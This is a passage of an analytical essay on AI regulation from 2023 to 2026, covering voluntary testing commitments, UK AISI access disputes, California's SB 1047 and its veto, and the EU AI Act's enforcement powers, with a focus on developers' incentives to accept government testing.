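In April 2024, Congress passed a law aimed at forcing ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of the video app TikTok, to sell the app. In 2022, ByteDance had tried to calm fears about the Chinese government by moving the default storage of American users' data to servers in the United States owned by the American company Oracle. An AI developer could conclude that Congress is able to carry out a threat against a large technology company, and that concessions may not help.

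## 2023 to mid-2024: testing promises made while new laws seemed likely

Congress seemed ready to regulate AI in spring 2023, a year before it passed the TikTok law. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and senators of both parties were discussing rules for the models behind it. Over the next twelve months, developers made promises about testing to the White House, to the British government and at an international summit in Seoul.

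### What developers heard from Washington

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the most capable models (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Under questioning from Senator Lindsey Graham, he backed an agency that could issue and revoke licences (Axios, 2023). IBM's witness opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. But Graham, a Republican, supported an agency, as did the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

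Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thought companies should be required to test their systems and give independent researchers access. He added that the industry didn't have to wait for Congress, and that he hoped it would act voluntarily, which social media companies had failed to do. This comes close to what Halfteck calls an implicit threat, except that Blumenthal did not offer to drop the law if the companies behaved well.

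The companies also heard reasons to doubt that a law was coming. Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called Congress's record on fast-changing technology humbling and said the Senate was created to slow things down. Cheddar reported "no immediate sign" that Congress would write sweeping rules, though federal agencies had promised to use existing laws against harmful AI products.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were inadequate for AI, so he organised a series of closed forums. More than 60 senators came to the first, on September 13, to hear from Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other guests. Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands (Schumer 2023).

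Raising a hand for "a role" did not commit a guest to any particular law, and the guests disagreed about a proposal from Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley for a new federal agency, according to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) described immediate action as still unlikely. A developer following the news that week had good reason to expect more talk of regulation but much less reason to expect a statute soon.

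On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving presidents power over industry for national defence. Developers of certain very large models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for the finished model, and the results of their own safety tests. Until officials set a better threshold, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, probably more than anyone had used for a model then on sale.

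The order showed that the White House could impose duties on developers without a vote in Congress, though it did not require them to give government testers access or to wait for approval before a release. Developers that made promises after October 2023 may therefore have been thinking about the president's existing powers as much as about new legislation.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

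Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had made their promises to the White House in July, three months before the order. They committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself, among other things.

The outsiders did not have to work for a government. A company could choose its own experts and decide how much access to give them and how long the test would last. The companies promised only to "work toward information sharing" with governments. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS, pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

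The promise also applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as a successor to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A rival whose new model only matched GPT-4 had no duty under the commitments to test it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text of the commitments, officials called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

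This fits poorly with the theory that the companies signed to avoid a law. If they believed the White House, they would not have expected signing to prevent one. They may have hoped that Congress would copy rules they already followed, or wanted to stay on good terms with the president. They may also have thought that legislators would lose interest once the promises existed, despite what officials said in July.

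### Downing Street and Bletchley Park

The British government obtained a more specific promise with a weaker threat of legislation. In May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that each agreed to let British officials test his company's latest models before release. Sunak's government was not preparing an AI bill and planned to rely on existing regulators.

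In June, Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, but his officials had not settled what that meant. They asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request. The two sides then agreed that the companies would not log the government's tests and the testers would not type classified information into the models. Officials concluded that they needed to keep the companies friendly, which suggests they did not think they had much to threaten them with.

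The first international AI Safety Summit followed in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit, ten companies and a group of governments recognised the importance of working together "on testing the next generation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) models". The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies and governments did not set a date for handing over models or a minimum length for tests, or agree on what should happen if testers found something dangerous.

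Sunak (2023) described the result more boldly in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, saying that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to test new models together before the public could use them. The UK government went further still in its summary of the whole summit, reporting agreement on "state-led testing" before release.

The session statement also left open which government should do the testing. It gave governments a growing role in evaluating models "developed within their countries", while leaving other governments free to protect their citizens from models used in their own countries. A California company could read this as a promise to let the US government test its models, with UK testing optional.

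### The dispute over British access

In February 2024, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out when the government would legislate. The government expected every country to want binding rules eventually, but would consider them only if it was "not sufficiently confident" that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. It also wanted to be sure that existing powers were inadequate and that a law would not unduly harm innovation.

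Of the official statements from this period, this one looks most like a textbook legislative threat, because it linked the law to how companies behaved and implied that good conduct would postpone it. The threat was mild, since the ministers promised not to rush and gave no deadline.

The companies were already uneasy about the tests. That month they pressed the government to speed them up and to explain how long they would take and what would happen if testers found a fault, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. The government answered that it would expect a company to act on any risks before launching, as MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* reported.

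In late April, Politico reported that three of the four main developers had not given UK AISI the access they had agreed to. They were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then one of the most powerful public models, without letting the institute test it first.

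Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Unnamed sources at the companies worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed launches.

Readers of the newsletter questioned whether the companies had broken a promise, because no published text set out specific duties. The center revised its opening paragraph in response. But one reader noted that the companies had not denied making a commitment when reporters asked them, though a denial would have been the obvious defence. The companies seem to have broken the agreement Sunak described in his speech, but not the looser one they signed at Bletchley.

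The government had more success with other requests. Before the summit, it had asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did so in time. But publishing a policy takes less effort than handing over an unreleased model, and outsiders can more easily check whether a company has done it.

In May, the AI Security Institute, which had tested one frontier model before release, gave a more positive account, describing "real engagement" from the leading companies. TIME later reported that Google's Gemini Ultra was among the models the institute tested early. Anthropic then gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its first release in June 2024, and OpenAI did the same with o1 later that year.

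It is unclear why Anthropic changed course within a few months. The bad press in April may have been enough, or the company may have solved the practical problems Clark had complained about. The threat of law was also growing. The Labour Party, which would win Britain's election in July, had promised "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models, and a strict safety bill was moving through California's legislature.

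*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024 without any statutory powers. British officials, however, said that developers came forward because the institute was "world leading". They also thought that a promised law would make it easier to work with more companies, which suggests that the institute's expertise alone may not have been enough to attract some developers.

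### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

By the next summit, in Seoul, the prospect of an American law had faded. On May 15, 2024, Schumer and three other senators published the result of their forums, a roadmap that left it to the Senate's committees to write AI laws. Its most concrete request was to raise spending on AI research to at least $32 billion a year.

Six days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems across the AI lifecycle", a clause quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025). They also promised to set limits for severe risks and not to develop or release a model they could not keep within those limits. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in France.

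In some ways this went further than the earlier promises, because the companies said in advance that they might hold back a product. But it was weaker on government testing than what Sunak had announced at Bletchley. The companies would consider the results of outside evaluations, including any by their home governments, "as appropriate". They would also explain how governments were involved in assessing risk, "if at all", so a company that gave government testers no access could keep that promise by saying so.

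The companies could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but they were expected to share more with governments. For its article *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, given the problems with access. A spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and did not mention any law.

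### How well companies kept the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published two years later by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, is the most careful check of the 2023 promises. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

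The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, and Meta 67%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September.

The scores for outside scrutiny were much lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for red-teaming that covered every kind of risk in the commitment. They were also the only two credited with sharing information with the government, for their August 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. By this standard, no company kept that part of its promise in the first 13 months. All 16 got a point, though, for joining a forum where companies could share information.

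A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof, though the company may have done the work in private. For example, Google received no credit for sharing information with a government, although it had let the British institute test Gemini Ultra. That test became public only in January 2025, and the researchers did not count press reports. Companies therefore probably cooperated somewhat more than the scores suggest.

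Wang and colleagues could not measure how much the promises changed what companies did. They suspected that the first signatories scored well because the commitments suited their existing practices. If so, signing required little change from those companies, and even a slight fear of legislation, or a wish for publicity from appearing at the White House, could have persuaded them.

### What the promises did to the chance of a law

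By the usual count, members of the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, introduced more than 150 bills on AI, and none became law. Many of the bills covered subjects such as deepfakes or federal agencies' own use of AI and would not have required anyone to test a frontier model. The count leaves out the AI provisions that Congress passed as part of its annual defence acts.

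The failure of the 150 AI bills is not very surprising, because the same Congress enacted fewer than 300 of the more than 15,000 bills introduced on all subjects, or under 2%. At that rate, two or three of the AI bills might have passed. An experienced lobbyist could have told a developer in 2023 that any given AI bill would probably fail.

Fear of a law still explains part of what developers did in 2023. Their chief executives were answering senators' questions about licensing, and the White House had told them in writing that binding rules would follow. But Altman was publicly asking for such rules. He may have sincerely wanted them, or he may have expected them to burden his competitors more, and in either case he would not have needed a threat to accept testing. The Downing Street promise is even harder to attribute to fear of a law, because Sunak had no bill.

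The developers' conduct in early 2024 suggests that any fear of legislation was too weak to make them delay a product. Britain had just told them that a law depended partly on whether they kept their voluntary promises, but three of the four main developers neglected their promises on testing. Meta's reply about American rules makes sense only if the company saw little danger in annoying Parliament.

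The promises may still have helped to forestall a law, even if the companies did not intend this. The evidence is better in Britain, where ministers cited voluntary commitments as a reason to learn more before legislating. But ministers were already reluctant to legislate when the companies made their promises, so the promises may have given them a convenient argument for a decision they had already made.

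The promises did not satisfy the U.S. senators who most wanted a law. Blumenthal and Hawley were calling for a new agency two months after the first companies signed. In April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, with the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King, proposed mandatory licensing for frontier developers. Schumer had found in September 2023 that nearly everyone wanted Congress to act but that they could not agree on how. This disagreement probably protected developers from a law more than their promises did.

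## 2024: California passes SB 1047 and the governor vetoes it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, an AI safety bill, on February 7, 2024, while senators in Washington disagreed about what to pass. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May. By July, Fortune (2024) reported, the bill was moving quickly towards becoming law, and Congress had mostly given up on AI until after the November elections. Developers used to discounting bills in Congress now had to take California's legislature into account.

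### What the final bill required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The computing threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order. The bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

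SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan that included a testing procedure, and be able to shut the model down. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which mattered to Meta because it gives its models away.

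The bill required the developer to assess, before releasing the model, whether it could cause or help cause critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It banned releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, a private auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Developers also had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with secrets removed, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

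The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those fines would be up to $10 million and $30 million, which a large company could easily pay. Damages after a disaster could cost it far more. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt, so the state could block a dangerous release if it persuaded a judge.

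The bill did not require developers to admit government testers, only to "consider" guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and similar bodies. But it did require the state's rules for auditors to be, at a minimum, consistent with the institute's guidance. The institute, a federal office with no power to compel anyone, would therefore have gained some influence over binding rules in California.

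### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter and would have created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certifications, accredit auditors and issue guidance on limiting harm, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would not support the bill as it stood, but would if lawmakers made all the changes on a long list. The committee amended the bill in mid-August. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the final text.

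| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Dropped it, but set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve state rules |
| Before any harm occurs, punish only missing, ignored or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited the main fines to harm or imminent threats, but let the attorney general seek court orders over any violation |
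| Count the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging its liability | Did so |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Removed them |
| Remove checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Leave contractors' staff out of the whistleblower protections | Kept them in |

Lawmakers also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury, which start-up founders had said could send developers to jail. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between Anthropic's own proposal and the original bill. The company judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was "not certain of this".

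Anthropic probably thought the bill had a good chance. It had asked for detailed changes, down to the cost at which a fine-tuned model should count as a new one, and few companies would do this work for a bill they expected to fail in committee. In August, a week before the Assembly voted, it wrote to the governor with advice on how to carry out the law if he signed it. Anthropic also worried that Congress would not act in time, and expected California to grapple with AI regulation "for years to come" whatever happened to SB 1047. It may have said some of this to look constructive, but it gave Newsom no reason to think a veto would end efforts to regulate AI in California.

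### The opponents and Elon Musk

On the same day as Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that dangers such as biological weapons are matters of national security, which the federal government should handle, and named the US AI Safety Institute among the agencies with the right expertise. It pointed to the voluntary commitments of 2023 and said it had endorsed a bill in Congress to give the institute formal backing. Since Congress had put off AI legislation until after the elections, this preference for federal rules placed little burden on OpenAI at the time.

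Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because the company mainly objected to a state enforcing the rules. OpenAI did not propose amendments, which suggests that it hoped to stop the bill altogether. It also noted that members of Congress from California had already urged Newsom to veto the bill if the Assembly passed it, so it knew that a veto could still stop the bill after the legislature approved it.

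The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* adds that, according to unnamed sources, OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty. If true, the pause is better evidence than the letter is that OpenAI took the bill seriously, since delaying an expansion has a cost. But OpenAI was fighting the bill, so it also had a motive to let the story get out.

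Meta had objected earlier. In June, the month after the state Senate passed the bill, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter about the company's "significant concerns". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted him as saying that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill envisaged, and that industry and governments were working together to choose some. Meta was thus using voluntary cooperation as an argument against a law. Sherman also thought the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly. According to the newspaper, Meta had never before publicly attacked a state's attempt to regulate AI, so the company seems to have started worrying once one chamber had passed the bill.

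The Markup reported that Google warned lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The warning shows that Google thought the bill worth opposing, but companies often give such warnings about bills with only a modest chance of becoming law.

On August 26, two days before the Assembly's vote, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted on social media that it was a tough call but he thought California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill" (Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). Musk had advocated AI regulation for years, but he had sued OpenAI twice and may have welcomed rules that would burden a rival. His post does not show whether he expected the bill to become law.

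Business groups were also preparing for the bill to pass. In the week before the Assembly voted, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) later told him that "there was no fixing this bill". By then, opponents seem to have seen the governor as their best chance of stopping it.

### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, a day before his deadline.

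The governor had hinted at his doubts in May, when he warned an AI symposium against over-regulating and chasing "a shiny object". But he also said that California had "an obligation to lead", so a developer in the audience could have concluded that a veto was possible but far from certain.

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for the veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. First, the bill covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, whether or not they were used in risky settings. Third, he wanted rules that were based on evidence of what AI systems can do and could keep pace with the technology.

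The complaint about small models is a weak reason for a veto, because it is a better argument for a wider law than for no law. The point about evidence is much stronger. The bill would have legally required developers to take "reasonable care" before there was agreement on how to test for the dangers. Even Anthropic, which leaned towards the bill, described best practice in AI safety as a subject of original research. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. California would have had to write binding rules for auditors by January 2027, with less access to weapons expertise than federal agencies have. If it got the rules wrong, developers might have spent their effort on the wrong tests.

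Wiener's supporters could answer that the bill let developers write their own safety plans, much as 16 companies had promised to do in Seoul. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it had no licensing system. The bill also allowed the state to update its rules every year. The audit rules and court orders are therefore the strongest grounds for the veto, and the duty to publish and follow a safety plan is the weakest.

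Wiener replied that the veto was a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. He complained that Newsom faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much (TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). He said developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and he blamed the "continuing paralysis" of Congress (*California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom*).

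Newsom left open the possibility of later legislation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He had also signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous 30 days. After the veto he commissioned a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). Wiener then introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025.

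### Why the legislature did not override the veto

A two-thirds override required 27 votes in the Senate, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), and SB 1047 had received 30 there. It required 54 in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48 in August. Another 16 Assembly votes had not been cast, so supporters might in theory have found the six they needed.

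Politics and timing made an override much harder. Lawmakers had finished their regular work at the end of August, and many were campaigning for the November elections. They had 60 days to reconsider a veto, not counting joint recesses, and the two-year legislature ended on November 30, according to the California State Assembly (2024). Wiener would have had to bring his colleagues back for the first override in decades, against a governor of their own party. Some lawmakers may also have found it easier to vote for the bill in August because they expected Newsom to stop it. FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, ends on September 29 with the veto still awaiting consideration.

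### The testing agreements of August 29

The US AI Safety Institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024, the day after the Assembly passed SB 1047 and the day of the Senate's final vote. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported the news at 10:00 UTC, or 3 a.m. in Sacramento, so the announcement almost certainly came before the Senate voted. The article also mentioned the California bill.

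Under the agreements, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

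The companies may have offered testing to fend off the bill, but NIST did not say when the talks started. The best evidence of that motive would be emails or drafts showing that the talks began or sped up after the state Senate's vote in May, or after the bill left committee in August. The companies are very unlikely to have been reacting to the Assembly's vote, which came only hours before the announcement. Anthropic had already mentioned its "collaboration" with the institute in its letter of August 21.

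Fear of SB 1047 was probably not the main reason companies signed testing agreements. Google and Meta both opposed the bill and would have been subject to it, but Google did not reach an agreement until May 2026, and Meta still had none that June. Anthropic signed even though it had just told Newsom that it could accept the bill. Under the cooperation formula, if a law would burden a company only slightly, the company has little reason to accept testing to make that law less likely.

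The agreements also didn't give the bill's supporters what they wanted. Wiener asked for safety plans, audits and liability, and had not offered to drop any of them if companies let federal testers in. Without such an offer, SB 1047 was a poor threat in Halfteck's sense, at least for testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic also still had their agreements in June 2026, long after the veto, which suggests that the bill was not their only reason for cooperating. The evidence is limited, though, because Newsom had left room for another California law, and a company might have kept cooperating to influence it.

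The bill may still have affected the agreements indirectly. OpenAI was arguing that federal agencies should handle these risks, and that argument would be more convincing if a federal agency was testing its models. So OpenAI had a reason to want an announcement before the bill reached Newsom, even if it would have signed the agreement anyway. A month later, Newsom cited the institute's work on national security risks as an example of the evidence he wanted, though he did not mention the testing agreements.

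A company that expected the bill to pass had another reason to work with the institute, because doing so could help it shape the law's effects. California's rules for auditors would have had to be consistent with the institute's guidance, and Anthropic had told Newsom that this guidance would probably draw on the institute's work with companies.

The timing alone therefore doesn't show why the companies signed. SB 1047 may well have influenced when they signed or how they later used the agreements, but they took different positions on the bill, so it seems unlikely that both signed mainly to stop it.

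### Two lessons for developers

A developer could learn from the veto that lobbying can stop a bill even after both chambers have passed it, which would give it less reason to let the government test its models. For example, suppose that refusing testing raises the chance of the legislature passing a bill from 50% to 60%, and that the law would cost the developer $500 million. If the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the governor would sign the bill, cooperating lowers the chance of a law by 8 percentage points and is worth $40 million. If the veto lowers its estimate to 40%, cooperating is worth $20 million.

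This changes if cooperation also influences the governor. Suppose the legislature has a 60% chance of passing a bill whatever companies do, and the governor has a 60% chance of signing it if they refuse testing but only 40% if they accept. The chance of a law is then 36% if they refuse and 24% if they accept, and the 12-point difference is worth $60 million. This version is plausible because Newsom's remark about the US institute suggests that federal work on AI safety can help a governor justify a veto.

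The bill's passage also showed that a large legislature is willing to pass a strict AI law over the objections of Google, Meta and OpenAI. If the developer had put the chance of passage at 20%, it would have valued the same effect on the governor at only $20 million. Learning that the chance is 60% triples the value of cooperation, provided that cooperation does influence the governor.

Legislators may be harder to persuade with voluntary testing. Wiener argued that the state should make safety measures compulsory because nobody knew who would run these companies in one year or five, or what pressure for profits they would face. More testing in 2024 would not have answered this objection, because a future chief executive could stop the tests.

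A developer that thinks the legislature may act can also try to reduce the cost of the law, as Anthropic did with some success. If amendments cut that cost from $500 million to $200 million, cooperation that was worth $60 million to the developer is now worth $24 million. An amendment that wins a company's support for a bill can therefore weaken the company's reason to accept voluntary testing.

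## 2021 to 2026: the European Union passes and begins to enforce its AI Act

EU legislators passed the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the California Assembly. Developers then had to guess how the Commission would use it.

### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's first draft sorted AI systems by what people used them for. It placed strict duties on software that screened job applicants and almost none on spam filters. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do both jobs. The Council's version of December 2022, which came six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, extended some duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. In June 2023 the Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a stricter text, which put duties on the company that built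 a model, regardless of how its customers used it.

Developers had lobbied against this. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft also wanted the burden to fall on companies that used a model for risky purposes. In May 2023, eight days after he recommended licensing to the US Senate, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Europe was probably too large a market to give up, which made a European law harder to escape.

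The most serious opposition came from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for these models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against the Parliament's text. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, well over the 35% needed to block a law in the Council, but they were one country short of a blocking minority, which also requires at least four countries.

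Negotiators kept the rules in December 2023 but narrowed them. They agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. They also exempted free, open-source models from some of the light duties and let companies use a code of practice to show compliance, which gave the three governments part of what they had asked for. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Lobbying had made the law easier to obey, as Anthropic's requests did in California, but nobody in Brussels could veto it as Governor Newsom could veto a California bill.

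### What the Commission can do with a powerful model

The Act's duties apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a model that can generate language at 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations in training, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing this risk.

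Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, can start by demanding the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance, according to *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Each request sets a deadline and warns of fines for false or incomplete answers.

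If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It may hire outside experts and demand access through an API, a connection that lets other software query the model, or by other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention what British testers most want, such as a version of the model without safeguards, though "other technical means" might cover it.

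Article 93 contains the strongest powers. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the text, a recall must be "necessary and appropriate" but does not have to follow an evaluation.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to breaches of the duties and to refusals to supply information, give access or carry out a required measure, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that refusing access would bring a fine of half that amount, the expected fine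 is €15 million, about what a demanding round of tests might cost.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Officials may therefore hear of a model while it is still in training, but the developer doesn't need their approval to release it.

The Act supplies the middle steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid that CAISI lacks. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it demands anything, then demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the developer. If, during a dialogue about measures, the developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The Act thus puts in writing the promise that Halfteck found was often unspoken, though only for one case at a time.

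### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties on new models began. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter asks developers of the riskiest models to send the AI Office a report on each model and to have independent outside evaluators test the model. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

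Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but called the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development of AI.

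A company that refuses to sign a code of practice must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission warned in 2025 that such companies might receive more requests for information and access. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Companies may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but regulators don't have to presume that a signatory complies.

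Signing the Code is therefore weak evidence that a company feared a new law, because the AI Act already applied to the signatories and the Code set out how to comply with it. Meta's refusal reveals a little more, since Meta either thought it could prove compliance more cheaply in its own way or doubted that the Commission would make much trouble for it. xAI accepted the one chapter that asks for outside evaluation, which suggests that such evaluation was not what developers minded most.

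### The long wait for Mythos

UK AISI had results on Mythos within a week of the model's announcement in April 2026, although it had no legal power to demand access. The European Commission had no access despite the AI Act, because its enforcement powers would not begin until August 2.

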